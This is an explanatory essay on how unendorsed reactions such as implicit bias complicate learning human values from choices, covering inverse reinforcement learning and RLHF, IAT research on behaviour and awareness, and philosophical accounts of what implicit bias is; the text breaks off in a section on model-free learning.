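# Unendorsed Reactions such as Implicit Bias in Models of Human Preferences and Values

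## What is an unendorsed reaction, and why is it a problem for learning values from behaviour?

An unendorsed reaction is an automatic response, feeling or tendency to act that a person does not approve of on reflection. The best-known example is implicit bias, an automatic tendency to favour or disfavour members of a social group, which may conflict with the person's stated views. One proposal for making AI systems respect human values is to have them infer those values from what people do. Unendorsed reactions make this difficult because people regularly do things that they themselves reject.

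A hiring manager sincerely believes that only qualifications should count. Most of her decisions are easy because one candidate is plainly stronger, but in close cases between a man and a woman, she usually picks the man. She doesn't notice the pattern, because each time the man seems a slightly better fit. When a colleague shows her a year of her decisions side by side, she is dismayed and says this is not how she wants to hire. If an AI system had observed all of those decisions and had to draw up shortlists for her, what should it conclude that she wants?

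The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) describes a man much like this manager. Frank believes that women and men are equally suited to careers, yet may hire men over equally qualified women. The dismay also has some basis, though only an anecdotal one, in the surprise and consternation people sometimes express when they learn their results on implicit bias tests.

Neither figure represents the typical employer. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) pooled 37 American audit studies, in which researchers send employers fictitious job applications and compare the responses. Across 243,202 applications, it found no statistically significant gender discrimination overall, though the extent varied by type of occupation. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (2023), a larger synthesis of 85 field audits, found that men's advantage in male-typed and mixed occupations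 had disappeared or slightly reversed from 2009 onwards, while discrimination against men in stereotypically female jobs persisted. These results are averages, which can be near zero even if individual managers discriminate in opposite directions. An employer's response to an application also doesn't show whether the employer would endorse that response on reflection. The example requires only one person whose automatic reaction differs from their considered view.

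Unendorsed reactions need not involve hiring or prejudice. A man who has given up smoking craves a cigarette after dinner and wishes he did not. A woman jumps back from a spider in her bath even though she knows it is harmless. Someone feels a flash of envy at a close friend's promotion and is immediately ashamed of it. These reactions differ in how much they affect behaviour. If the man gives in to his craving often enough, he leaves a long record of purchases that look like any others. The woman's flinch is so fast that it is doubtful whether it counts as a choice. The envy may leave no trace, or only a late and lukewarm message of congratulation, so a system learning from behaviour has either no evidence of it or evidence that is easy to misread.

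### What "preference" and "bias" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) starts from the basic philosophical sense of a preference, a subjective comparative evaluation in which a person ranks one thing above another. This definition does not settle what counts as evidence of the ranking.

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from choices by assuming that people choose what they want. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice and drop mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but the technique is still used. In the simplest version of the technique, if someone picks X when Y was also available, X counts as at least as good as Y for that person. By this standard, the manager prefers men in close cases. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked, and by that standard she is indifferent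 to the candidate's sex.

An idealised preference is one that the person would have under better conditions. The philosopher Richard Arneson describes these conditions as thorough deliberation with full relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Under them, the manager would presumably keep her commitment to qualifications and lose her bias towards men. But this is a guess about a hypothetical person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there seems to be no easy way to work out idealised preferences from actual ones. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel also argues that anyone who wants an AI system to follow informed preferences must apply a corrective filter to the preferences they observe, and that the method then stops being strictly empirical. He objects to following unfiltered preferences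 too, since people also choose things that harm them, for instance through addiction.

The manager's dismay suggests that she would rather not have the lean. This is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or act on. Philosophers call a person's reflective approval of her own motives "endorsement", and they disagree about how much authority it has.

"Bias" is also ambiguous. In the study of prejudice it means a lean for or against a group, while in models of decision-making it means a systematic departure from what would best serve the person's own preferences. A manager who openly wanted to hire men, and did so efficiently, would be biased only in the first sense. In a post titled *What are biases, anyway?*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that the word covers several kinds of mathematical object. Limited reasoning power changes how a person predicts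 consequences. Weakness of will changes the weights on preferences the person already has. Prejudice, which he describes as an instinctive reaction that people do not consciously endorse and would prefer to be rid of, has the same form as a preference in his classification. So it is not obvious that a reaction is an error just because the person who has it disowns it.

### Inferring values from choices

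Value learning is the project of having an AI system infer what people value, from behaviour or other evidence, so that it can act accordingly. Much of this work represents what a person values as a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer supplies the reward function, and the system searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning runs in the opposite direction. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Since people do not behave optimally, later researchers usually assume that they choose well but noisily, according to a formula known as Boltzmann rationality:

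P(c) = exp(β · R(c)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′))

Here P(c) is the probability that the person picks option c, and R(c) is the reward of that option. The exponential function, exp, makes every term positive and turns equal differences in reward into equal ratios of probability. The sum runs over all available options c′, so the probabilities add up to one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes β (beta) as expressing how rational the person is. When β is zero, the person chooses at random. As β grows, the probability that they pick the best option approaches one. If there are two options and their rewards differ by one unit, the person picks the better one 73% of the time when β is one and more than 99% of the time when β is five.

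To learn from choices, a system applies the formula in reverse. It starts with a prior probability for each possible reward function, multiplies this by the probability of the observed choices under that function, and rescales the results to sum to one. This shifts probability toward the reward functions that make the person's choices more likely.

The trouble for the manager becomes visible when the choice is between a man and a woman with equal qualifications. Dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms leaves

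ln [P(man) / P(woman)] = β · [R(man) − R(woman)]

If she picks the man more often than the woman, the left side is positive, so the right side must be positive too. In the standard version β cannot be negative, so the man must have the higher reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), for instance, allows β to be zero or higher. The formula accounts for human error only through β, and lowering β brings all choices closer to an even split without favouring either side. This kind of noise can hide something that a person wants, but it cannot produce a steady lean towards something that she does not want. Random slips average out over a long record while the lean remains, so more data only strengthen the conclusion that the manager wants to hire men.

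A designer could block this conclusion by forbidding the reward function to depend on sex. The model would then either predict an even split in close cases, and fit her record badly, or attribute the lean to something else that differs between men's and women's applications, such as gaps in employment. More importantly, the judgement that she does not want the lean would come from the designer, not from her choices.

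The same mechanism produces wrong inferences from failings unrelated to prejudice. In an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans described Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. They fitted a model in which she acts optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, the model put most of its probability on her not caring about the task. When she finally did the work, its estimate of how much she cared rose only to about where it had begun, because the model now explained the whole sequence as very noisy behaviour. A second model, which allowed that she might give disproportionate weight to immediate unpleasantness, never became as confident that she did not care. It did better because its builders had anticipated this weakness.

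Reflexes make it hard to say what counts as an action, which must be settled before values can be inferred from actions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who is attacked and hits back before he has time to think. Whether the blow is informative about his values depends on the mental process behind it, which the algorithm never observes. Using an off-the-shelf program to recognise actions in video would mean assuming an answer. The flinch from the spider raises the same problem.

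Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the distribution that assumes least about a person who is content with nearly optimal results, and they show that it can handle very different kinds of evidence, from comparisons between two options to a decision to switch a robot off. However, the formula treats departures from optimal choice as random noise. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people depart from optimal choice in systematic ways, for example by reacting to how a question is framed, and that random noise does not capture this. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate argue more broadly that all of the common models linking preferences to behaviour are much simpler than the real relationship, and may therefore lead to systematic errors on real data.

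### How far the assumption reaches

Inverse reinforcement learning was first applied to small decision problems and is now also applied to language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses it as a framework for reviewing work on alignment, the effort to make these models act in accordance with human values. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes a method that trains a classifier to tell expert answers from a model's own, then rewards the model for answers it classifies as an expert's. Any consistent difference between the two kinds of answer can affect the reward if it shows up in the few features the designers chose, such as helpfulness and length.

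More often, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. With two options, the noisy-choice formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, a standard tool for this purpose. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses this model to argue that if raters' condition at the time makes their judgments lean in a consistent direction, the reward model is likely to learn the lean as higher reward for the answers it favours.

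Researchers seem to rarely ask whether what people choose is what they value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% based values on principles. Most (87%) relied, explicitly or implicitly, on utility maximisation, the pursuit of the highest score on a single numerical scale.

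Smart and colleagues started from four highly cited papers, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept those in which values were a central concern. All four starting papers belong to the tradition of training models on human comparisons, so the sample was bound to lean towards preferences. The annotators also agreed less about whether a paper defines values (75% of the time) than about whether it treats them as preferences or principles (86%), so the finding about definitions is less certain. Even so, the pattern is strong enough to matter here. A method that equates values with preferences, and preferences with choices, cannot take into account the manager's objection to her own record. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are insufficient for robust alignment, but observes that existing systems still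 tend to give users what their clicks suggest they want.

### Three candidate treatments

To represent the manager's objection, a model of her needs at least a reward function and what Armstrong calls a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, including any errors made along the way. Such a model could account for her tendency to favour men in three main ways.

- A **preference model** puts the lean into the reward function, so that hiring men is one of the things she wants, whatever she says about it.
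- An **error model** puts it into the planner, so that she wants the best-qualified candidate and misses in a predictable direction.
- A **separate-component model** gives it a term of its own, distinct from both her wants and her errors in pursuing them, whose influence varies with the situation; haste might strengthen it, for example, and a second look at the files might weaken it.

If the system that draws up the manager's shortlists simply serves the wants attributed to her under each model, it would keep favouring men in close cases under the preference model and remove that bias under the error model. Under the separate-component model, it would also have to find out when the reaction is affecting her choices and whether she wants any part of it to count.

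## What do measurements of implicit bias show?

The manager's hiring record shows a lean towards men but not what caused it. Psychologists have tried to measure automatic reactions away from any real decision, most often with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998. If high scores identified people whose reactions lead them to act against their own wishes, a designer could use the test to decide which parts of their behaviour to discount. For that, scores would have to correlate with behaviour, and people would have to disown the reactions behind their scores. Scores do correlate with behaviour, but only weakly, and the test doesn't measure whether people disown their reactions.

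### How the test works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the Implicit Association Test with a version about gender and careers. Words appear on a screen one at a time. Some are names, such as Michelle, and others, such as Business, relate to work or home life. The person sorts each word to the left or right as quickly and accurately as possible. In the stereotype-consistent task, female names and family words go to one side, and male names and career words go to the other. The stereotype-inconsistent task pairs male names with family words and female names with career words. Most people are faster and more accurate when the pairings match the stereotype. The usual interpretation is that they associate women with family and men with careers, which makes it easier to sort the associated words to the same side.

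The score compares performance on the two tasks. Researchers commonly compute it as

D = (mean time in inconsistent task − mean time in consistent task) / standard deviation of all response times

The standard deviation measures how widely the person's response times spread. Dividing by it keeps people from getting high scores just because they are slow at everything. Errors usually count as added response time. Someone who averages 850 milliseconds in the inconsistent task and 700 in the consistent one, with a standard deviation of 300, scores 0.5. A score of zero means the pairings made no difference to the person's average time.

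Another version pairs Black and white faces with good and bad words. In a review of more than 700,000 people who took it, over 70% of white participants found it easier to pair white faces with good words and Black faces with bad ones. This result is comparative, so it could reflect a liking for one group, a dislike of the other, or both. It also comes from more than one mental process. Older people tend to score higher than younger people, and the Encyclopedia notes that they may have stronger preferences or may just be worse at controlling their responses.

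An individual's score is also unstable, though averages for large groups are much steadier. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai et al., 2019) pooled studies that tested people before and after an experimental procedure. The before and after scores correlated at .35 on implicit measures and .74 on self-reports. (A correlation of zero means no linear relationship and one means a perfect match. At .35, the earlier score accounts for about 12% of the variation in the later one.) The .35 figure probably understates the stability of the IAT, because some procedures were meant to change scores and some studies used less reliable tests. But long-term studies also find that implicit scores vary more than self-reports over days, weeks and months. Some of this variation is measurement error, and some may be real change. For example, a person may react differently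 to pictures of women leaders after watching a documentary about one.

Scores on implicit measures correlate only weakly with what people report about themselves. The Encyclopedia puts typical correlations at .2 to .25. For race, *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) reports an average correlation of .14 in the studies it reviewed, and cites .27 from an online sample of 732,881 people. The correlation is much higher on some topics, and Forscher and colleagues mention .70 for attitudes towards Democrats and Republicans.

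Noisy measurement lowers any correlation, so the gap between scores and self-reports may be partly an artefact. The blog Replication Index argues that race IAT scores and self-reports correlate highly once random and systematic errors are removed. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* also points to research in which both reflect the same underlying attitude, and describes the validity of the test as heavily debated. Correcting roughly for random error alone gives more moderate correlations. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, here √(.35 × .74), or about .51. This raises .14 to about .28 and .27 to about .53. The correction is probably too large, because it treats all instability as noise, yet the two measures are still far from identical. However, it does not remove systematic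 error, which is the subject of much of the dispute.

### Scores and behaviour

If the reaction that the IAT measures also affects real decisions, people with higher scores should discriminate more. Oswald and colleagues pooled 298 correlations from 86 samples, covering racial and ethnic discrimination in outcomes from ratings of strangers to votes. The average correlation between IAT scores and these outcomes was .14, and simple self-report measures did about as well, at .12. For subtle behaviour such as posture and facial expression, where automatic attitudes should matter most according to early theories, the IAT's average was .07, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

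An earlier review by Greenwald and colleagues found a higher correlation for race (.236) than Oswald's team did (.148). Greenwald (2015) attributes the difference mainly to which results each team counted. The earlier review included only correlations that its authors had reason to expect, while Oswald's team also included many for which no theory predicted a relationship.

*Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018), a larger synthesis co-written by Greenwald, covered 217 research reports and 36,071 people. On average, standard IATs correlated with behaviour towards social groups at about .10, so critics and defenders of the test report similarly small averages. If test scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .10 means that about 53% of people with above-average scores would also discriminate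 more than average, compared with 50% if there were no relationship.

Correlations vary widely around the average. Kurdi and colleagues estimated that 90% of true correlations in this field lie between −.14 and .32. Thirteen studies that combined several desirable features, such as a close match between what the test and the behaviour were about, averaged .37, while six that scored low on those features averaged .02. Better measurement might explain the higher figure, but one of the features was that the study declared the link with behaviour to be its main focus, and researchers may be more inclined to do that after finding a link. Most of the underlying studies were also very small, with a median sample of 40 people, which is too few to reliably detect a correlation below .43.

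After allowing for measurement error, Kurdi and colleagues found that implicit measures and self-reports each made a small, separate contribution to predicting behaviour (standardised coefficients of .14 and .11, respectively). They had to estimate the reliability of most measures because few studies had reported it.

They also found that implicit scores predicted deliberate behaviour as well as they predicted behaviour that is hard to control. A designer modelling the manager therefore can't assume that an automatic reaction affects only snap decisions. It might also affect the manager's careful reading of two files. But the comparison is across different studies, so it doesn't test whether haste makes the reaction stronger within one person. Forscher and colleagues provide some evidence that it might, because procedures that strained people's mental resources raised implicit bias scores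 by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Even a strong correlation between implicit bias scores and discrimination would not establish that the reaction causes the behaviour, because both might come from something else, such as beliefs a person has absorbed from their surroundings. An experiment can provide better evidence by changing the score and checking whether behaviour changes too. Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies, with 87,418 participants in total, that tried to change scores on implicit measures. Several methods worked, at least briefly. Procedures that directly weakened an association, for example by pairing a group with positive images, lowered scores by .23 standard deviations, and procedures that gave people a goal of being less biased lowered them by .29.

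Directly weakening an association changed behaviour by .10 standard deviations, which the researchers call trivial. Six procedures that made people feel threatened changed behaviour by .39 standard deviations but left implicit scores about the same. In the 63 samples with enough data to test whether procedures changed behaviour by changing implicit scores, the researchers found no evidence that they did.

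This counts against trying to reduce discrimination by changing people's scores. It is weaker evidence that the underlying reaction has no effect on behaviour, because only about one sample in six included a behavioural measure, most experiments lasted a single session, and over 80% of samples consisted entirely of university students. People can also lower their scores by responding strategically, which may change only how they perform on the test. If a procedure improves test performance without changing the reaction, we shouldn't expect behaviour to change, even if the reaction does affect it.

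### Are people unaware of the reaction?

Implicit bias is often called unconscious bias, and an influential early definition included a failure of introspection. In 2014, Adam Hahn and colleagues tested this by asking people to predict their results on five IATs about different pairs of social groups before taking them. *Awareness of implicit attitudes revisited* pooled 17 exact replications that Hahn ran or closely supervised. The corrected correlation between predictions and scores within each person averaged .56, with .61 in laboratory studies and .37 online. People therefore have a fair idea of which tests will show more bias in them, which is different from knowing how biased they are compared with others.

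Participants could have predicted their scores accurately just by guessing what most people's results look like. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, checked this with five tests of gender stereotypes, the kind most relevant to the manager. Shared knowledge explained part of the accuracy, but people's own predictions matched their scores better than randomly chosen others' predictions did. *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) extended the result to implicit measures other than the IAT.

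People might instead infer their scores from their ordinary opinions, which would work whenever the two agree. *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* reports experiments in which participants acquired new attitudes in the laboratory, so researchers could examine cases where implicit and explicit attitudes differed. Participants predicted their implicit attitudes moderately well when the two agreed (a standardised coefficient of .38) and poorly when they differed (.11). The manager's implicit and explicit attitudes differ, so this result is a reason not to assume that she could have reported her lean if asked. However, she has had years to notice how she reacts to men and women at work, whereas these participants were judging attitudes they had only just formed. Neither line of research settles whether she could have reported her lean.

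People also understate reactions that they can predict. *Awareness and Calibration* (Goedderz and Hahn, 2024) compared people's predictions about social groups with their predictions about foods. Participants predicted the pattern of their scores about equally well in both cases, but they tended to call reactions to social groups mild when they would have called similar reactions to foods moderate or strong. Goedderz (2023) observes that people who predict their pattern correctly may still underestimate their scores.

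"Unaware" can therefore mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by Gawronski and colleagues that people usually know the content of their implicit biases, but not where they came from or how they affect behaviour. The manager could know that "engineer" brings a man to mind without knowing that this sways her close decisions.

### Do people reject it?

Researchers usually compare a person's IAT score with a self-report, often a feeling thermometer, on which people rate how warm or cold they feel towards each group. Neither the IAT nor the thermometer measures whether people approve of their reactions. So if someone reports equal warmth but has a biased score, that doesn't establish that they have a reaction at odds with their values.

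In *‘I Love Women’* (*Synthese*), the philosophers Reis-Dennis and Yao argue that this conclusion doesn't follow. They imagine a man who believes that women belong on a pedestal and lack the aptitude for public office. He can sincerely report feeling at least as warmly towards women as towards men. If he is quick to pair women with the home, the test has picked up what he openly believes. But a study that relied on the thermometer would count him as an egalitarian with a hidden bias.

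More detailed questionnaires help, but Reis-Dennis and Yao doubt that they solve the problem. Someone can score low for prejudice overall and still give one strongly prejudiced answer, which might be enough to produce the biased associations. Surprise at a test result does not prove inner conflict either. A father may be surprised to find himself crying at his child's wedding even though the tears express feelings he fully accepts, and someone with a limited understanding of what equality requires may be surprised to fall short of it. Reis-Dennis and Yao claim only that the research has not ruled out explicit prejudice as the explanation. Some evidence supports them. When participants in experiments believe that the researcher can detect false answers, their self-reports move closer to their implicit scores, which suggests that concealment explains part of the usual gap.

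Kurdi and colleagues' finding that implicit scores predict behaviour over and above self-reports is a weak reply, because the additional prediction might come from any explicit prejudice that the questionnaires miss. The Encyclopedia gives a better reply in answering earlier critics who made related claims. It accepts that beliefs contribute to implicit scores but denies that this makes the scores redundant. People who call coriander disgusting will probably recoil from it too, but recoiling is different from holding the opinion.

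Experiments strengthen this reply because they can separate the two kinds of measure without relying on anyone's account of their values. Forscher and colleagues found that several procedures shifted implicit scores significantly more than self-reports, and they cite a study in which the presence of a Black experimenter changed implicit scores but not self-reports. A settled belief about racial hierarchy seems unlikely to vary with who is in the room. Attitudes that researchers create in the laboratory are even stronger evidence, because participants have no long-held prejudice about the targets and their implicit and explicit attitudes can still diverge.

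A quick response can depart from a person's stated view, and Reis-Dennis and Yao allow for this. Their objection still holds against the common practice of labelling individuals, or whole samples, as well-meaning people with unwanted biases because their feeling thermometer ratings and IAT scores differ. But it leaves open whether a person endorses the attitudes they report, which matters more for value learning. Reis-Dennis and Yao define explicit attitudes as those a person could report if asked, and a person can report an attitude they reject, as when a man who has given up smoking describes his craving.

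People's responses to their own reactions would give more direct evidence of whether they reject those reactions. Rahmani Azad and colleagues found that predicting their scores led participants to acknowledge bias, which is a step towards judging it. Some methods of self-control go further by teaching people to notice the discomfort they feel when a prejudiced response conflicts with their egalitarian goals. These methods depend on some people rejecting such responses, but they don't show how common that is among people with high scores.

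### What a modeller may assume

An automatic reaction starts without intention and is hard to suppress. An unconscious one has content, a source or effects that the person doesn't notice. Being automatic, unconscious or unendorsed doesn't guarantee either of the other two, though popular accounts of implicit bias often treat the three properties as if they always occurred together. Reis-Dennis and Yao describe a classical pianist who instantly associates Muzak with badness and firmly believes that it is bad. Her reaction is automatic, but she is aware of it and endorses it. A former smoker's craving is also automatic and conscious, but he wishes he didn't have it. Somebody else might learn of a bias they had never noticed and decide, on reflection, that it had been sound judgement.

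The properties can also change separately. When the manager's colleague showed her the year of decisions, her lean stopped being unconscious, and she rejected it. It may have remained as automatic as before. (What kind of mental state could behave like this is a matter of dispute among psychologists and philosophers.)

A model of her therefore needs to represent separately how fast and involuntary the reaction is, what she knows about it, and whether she approves of it, with separate evidence for each. If she got a high score on a gender IAT, the system that drafts her shortlists would have slightly more reason to expect her to favour men in future. The score would give it no more reason to think she would want this tendency corrected, though her dismay at the record is evidence that she would.

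## What kind of mental state is an implicit bias?

The manager rejects her bias towards men but may keep favouring them. Whether this bias is a want, an error or something else depends partly on what causes it. If she holds a mistaken belief about women's abilities, good evidence ought to correct it, and the mistake belongs in the planner. If she simply likes male colleagues, the bias looks more like a want. If a woman's name triggers a response that bypasses both her beliefs and her wants, the model needs a separate term for that response.

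Philosophers and psychologists have defended versions of all three views without settling the matter. But the experiments count against two extremes, because automatic reactions respond to new information more readily than a blind habit would and less reliably than an ordinary belief should.

### Aliefs

The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass walkway that extends 70 feet past the canyon's rim, 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. People who step onto it believe it will hold them. Yet one visitor clung to the side with one hand and a guard's arm with the other, too afraid to approach the transparent middle. In *Alief and Belief* (2007), the philosopher Tamar Gendler coined the word "alief" for the state behind such reactions. An alief is a bundle of three things that a cue sets off together: a representation (a long drop), a feeling (fear) and a readiness to act (stepping back).

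Gendler argues by ruling out alternatives. The frightened visitor isn't trying to fool anyone, and she isn't deceiving herself, since she will readily say that the walkway is safe. Doubt doesn't explain such cases either. If people watching a horror film doubted that the monster would stay on the screen, they would be relieved afterward that it had, and nobody is. Forgetting can't fully explain these reactions, because, Gendler says, the people in psychologist Paul Rozin's research who balk at soup from a brand-new bedpan hesitate even while thinking hard about the fact that the bedpan is sterile.

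How an ordinary belief affects behaviour depends on what the person wants. The belief that a ledge is high draws a thrill-seeker towards it and keeps a nervous walker away. An alief, by contrast, has its response built in. If the manager's bias is an alief, a woman's name on an engineering application might trigger slight unease and an urge to move on, whatever the manager wants from the hire. Neither a reward function nor a mistaken belief captures this built-in response, so the separate-component model fits best.

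The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics doubt aliefs are a single kind of mental state. Gendler applies the term to phobias, fear while watching films, bad habits and implicit bias. Each of these might result from a combination of familiar states, such as perceptions, beliefs and desires. If so, "alief" would label a pattern without explaining it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether such a state can adapt. Gendler holds that a typical alief does not change when the person gets new information. In Michael Brownstein and Alex Madva's rival version, a striking feature of the situation causes tension, the tension prompts an action, and the state adjusts according to whether the action relieves the tension. A reaction like this can improve with practice, so it could underlie skill as well as prejudice. A designer who adopted the rival version couldn't treat the manager's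 lean as fixed.

### Beliefs and near-beliefs

Most psychologists who study implicit bias think it is an association, such as a link in memory between "woman" and "home". Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, uses this assumption to derive a test. To weaken an association, a person has to encounter its two halves separately or pair one of them with an opposite feeling. Reasoning should not weaken it. If a bell makes someone hungry because it has always come before dinner, a good argument against being hungry will not take the hunger away. So if argument changes an implicit bias, the bias is not an association.

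Mandelbaum contends that argument does change implicit biases, and concludes that they are unconscious beliefs. An association only makes one idea bring another to mind, whereas a belief has the form of a statement, such as "women make worse engineers", from which further conclusions follow. Other evidence also supports this view. The Encyclopedia cites work in which a single instruction changed people's responses on implicit measures. *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing* (Melnikoff and Kurdi, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which participants read one statement revealing that a person they thought moral was immoral. Their automatic evaluations of that person immediately turned from positive to negative.

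The manager also sincerely believes that women are equally capable. Belief theorists reply that minds are fragmented, so contradictory beliefs can guide behaviour in different contexts. Mandelbaum goes further and defends a theory, inspired by Spinoza, on which people automatically believe every idea they entertain and can reject it only afterwards. The manager would then have come to believe the stereotype just by understanding it, which is very different from what most people mean by "belief".

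Madva's *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias* discusses a finding that the size of people's implicit racial bias did not correlate with their own stated beliefs about race, but did correlate with their reports of what most white Americans believe. This fits Mandelbaum's theory, since these people may have unconsciously believed the stereotype. Madva thinks instead that the problem is how readily knowledge of a stereotype comes to mind. On his view, the manager may have no false belief to correct. She needs that knowledge to stay in the background while she compares two files, but to be available when she wonders whether her firm treats women fairly.

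The belief view has particular trouble explaining how implicit attitudes respond to negation. A belief should respond to the logical form of what a person learns, so "she is dishonest" and "it is false that she is dishonest" should have opposite effects. But the Encyclopedia cites research in which people formed equivalent implicit attitudes from a piece of information and from its negation. Madva (2016), in *Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs*, argues that implicit attitudes are sensitive only to the order and arrangement in which people think, see or hear things, though he grants that gaps in the evidence leave the question open.

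If Madva is right, Mandelbaum's test is less decisive than it looks. An argument that women make good engineers makes the listener think of "women" and "good engineers" together, so it might work by building an association. *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments* (Byrd, 2019) instead concludes that even if some interventions don't work through association, the associative view and its recent rival would both be false.

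In *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, Neil Levy takes a middle position and calls implicit attitudes "patchy endorsements". He agrees with Mandelbaum that they support transitions resembling inference, which mere associations could not do. But he denies that they are beliefs, because they do not affect behaviour as systematically as beliefs and desires do. His view can explain why implicit attitudes respond to argument yet fail to register negation. However, almost any experimental result is compatible with the theory unless it specifies in advance which inferences implicit attitudes will support. Nanay (2021), in *Implicit Bias as Mental Imagery*, argues that implicit bias is mental imagery rather than association or belief. By mental imagery he means perceptual processing that the senses do not directly trigger. For example, the manager might picture a man on reading "engineer".

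If the manager's bias is a false belief, the error model fits her, and correcting the belief should bring her hiring into line with what she wants. If it is a patchy endorsement, the correction might work when she writes a job advertisement but fail when she ranks two candidates. A separate component whose influence varies between tasks would represent that better.

### Likings, traits and situations

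The most direct support for the preference model comes from Russell Fazio's psychological theory, MODE. On this theory, a person has one stored attitude (a liking or disliking) towards a thing, rather than separate implicit and explicit attitudes. The stored attitude guides behaviour when the person lacks the time or motivation to deliberate, but other considerations can override it when the person has enough of both. The Encyclopedia notes that one might regard the automatic attitude as the person's "true" one. On that view, the manager would like men better as colleagues, and her principles would sometimes override that preference.

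MODE suggests that implicit scores should predict snap behaviour better than careful behaviour, but the 2018 synthesis by Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues found no such difference. Even if MODE is right about what the manager likes, she may not want to hire on that basis.

Other philosophers doubt that a single inner state underlies the behaviour. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means being disposed to act, feel and speak roughly as people expect a believer to. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) considers a person who sincerely professes that the races are intellectually equal but often acts otherwise. The person's judgement in the moment diverges from their wider dispositions, and their belief is "in-between". A later version of the paper gives a more mundane case. Ben learns from an email that a bridge is closed and realises he must take another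 route, but on each of the next two days he finds himself driving towards the bridge.

Gendler denies that her own cases involve partial belief. The Skywalk visitor would bet on the walkway's safety and reason correctly from it, so she fully believes the walkway is safe. The manager is harder to classify, because her bias appears across a year of decisions central to her work. If Schwitzgebel's description fits her, a designer could use an error model in which she only partly believes that the candidates are equal.

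Edouard Machery treats attitudes, though not beliefs, as dispositions. In his view, a person's attitude towards a group rests on several psychological bases, including feelings, associations, impulses and beliefs, and an implicit test measures only one of them. That would help explain why different implicit tests often give conflicting results. The manager would have one mixed attitude towards women at work, shaped by both her principles and her associations. This account comes closest to a preference model, provided the designer is willing to count liking something as wanting it.

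Trait theories have a weakness that should also concern anyone who infers preferences from choices. A trait summarises how a person tends to behave, so it may not identify what caused any particular decision. Trait explanations can also be circular, as when observers attribute a bias to the manager because she hires men and then cite the bias to explain why she hires them.

The psychologist Keith Payne and colleagues locate much of implicit bias in people's surroundings. They compare it to "the wave" at a baseball game, where a spectator's seat and the wave's position are better predictors of whether they stand than their feelings about the wave. If the surroundings keep bringing the same stereotypes to mind, that would explain why group averages are steadier than individuals' scores, and why children's averages are nearly the same as adults'. But the model does not explain how a situation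 brings a stereotype to mind, or why two people in the same office might react differently. For the manager, it suggests a separate component that depends on where she works and what she has just seen.

### One kind or several?

Each of these accounts might be right about some biases and wrong about others. Holroyd and Sweetman, in *The Heterogeneity of Implicit Biases*, argue that implicit biases differ in their content and effects. Some link Black men with weapons, while others affect judgements of competence when people read CVs. White people's visible tension in conversation with Black people may have a different source. One hiring process can involve several of these, so a remedy that reduces bias in shortlisting may not reduce it in interviews.

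Two biases can differ in content and still be the same kind of state, just as a belief about weapons and a belief about competence are both beliefs. Holroyd and Sweetman themselves reject the best-known proposal for dividing implicit biases by underlying process, which separates emotional biases from those that concern meaning. They reject it because words classed as emotional, such as "loyal", also have meaning, and words classed under meaning, such as "intellectual", also express approval. Their case is therefore stronger as a warning against generalising than as evidence for several mechanisms. Mandelbaum concedes much of their case, describing his own assumption that implicit bias is a single phenomenon as an idealisation that is probably false. A designer can't assume that a model which fits how the manager sorts CVs will also fit her manner in interviews.

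### Values learned from experience

A more recent account borrows from reinforcement learning and makes the difference between an automatic reaction and a belief mathematically precise. A "model-free" learner stores one number for each option, its cached value, and adjusts the number after each outcome:

V ← V + α · (r − V)

Here V is the cached value, r is the reward the learner has just received, and α is a learning rate between zero and one. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. A "model-based" learner instead keeps a map of what leads to what, and uses it to find the option that best serves its current goal.

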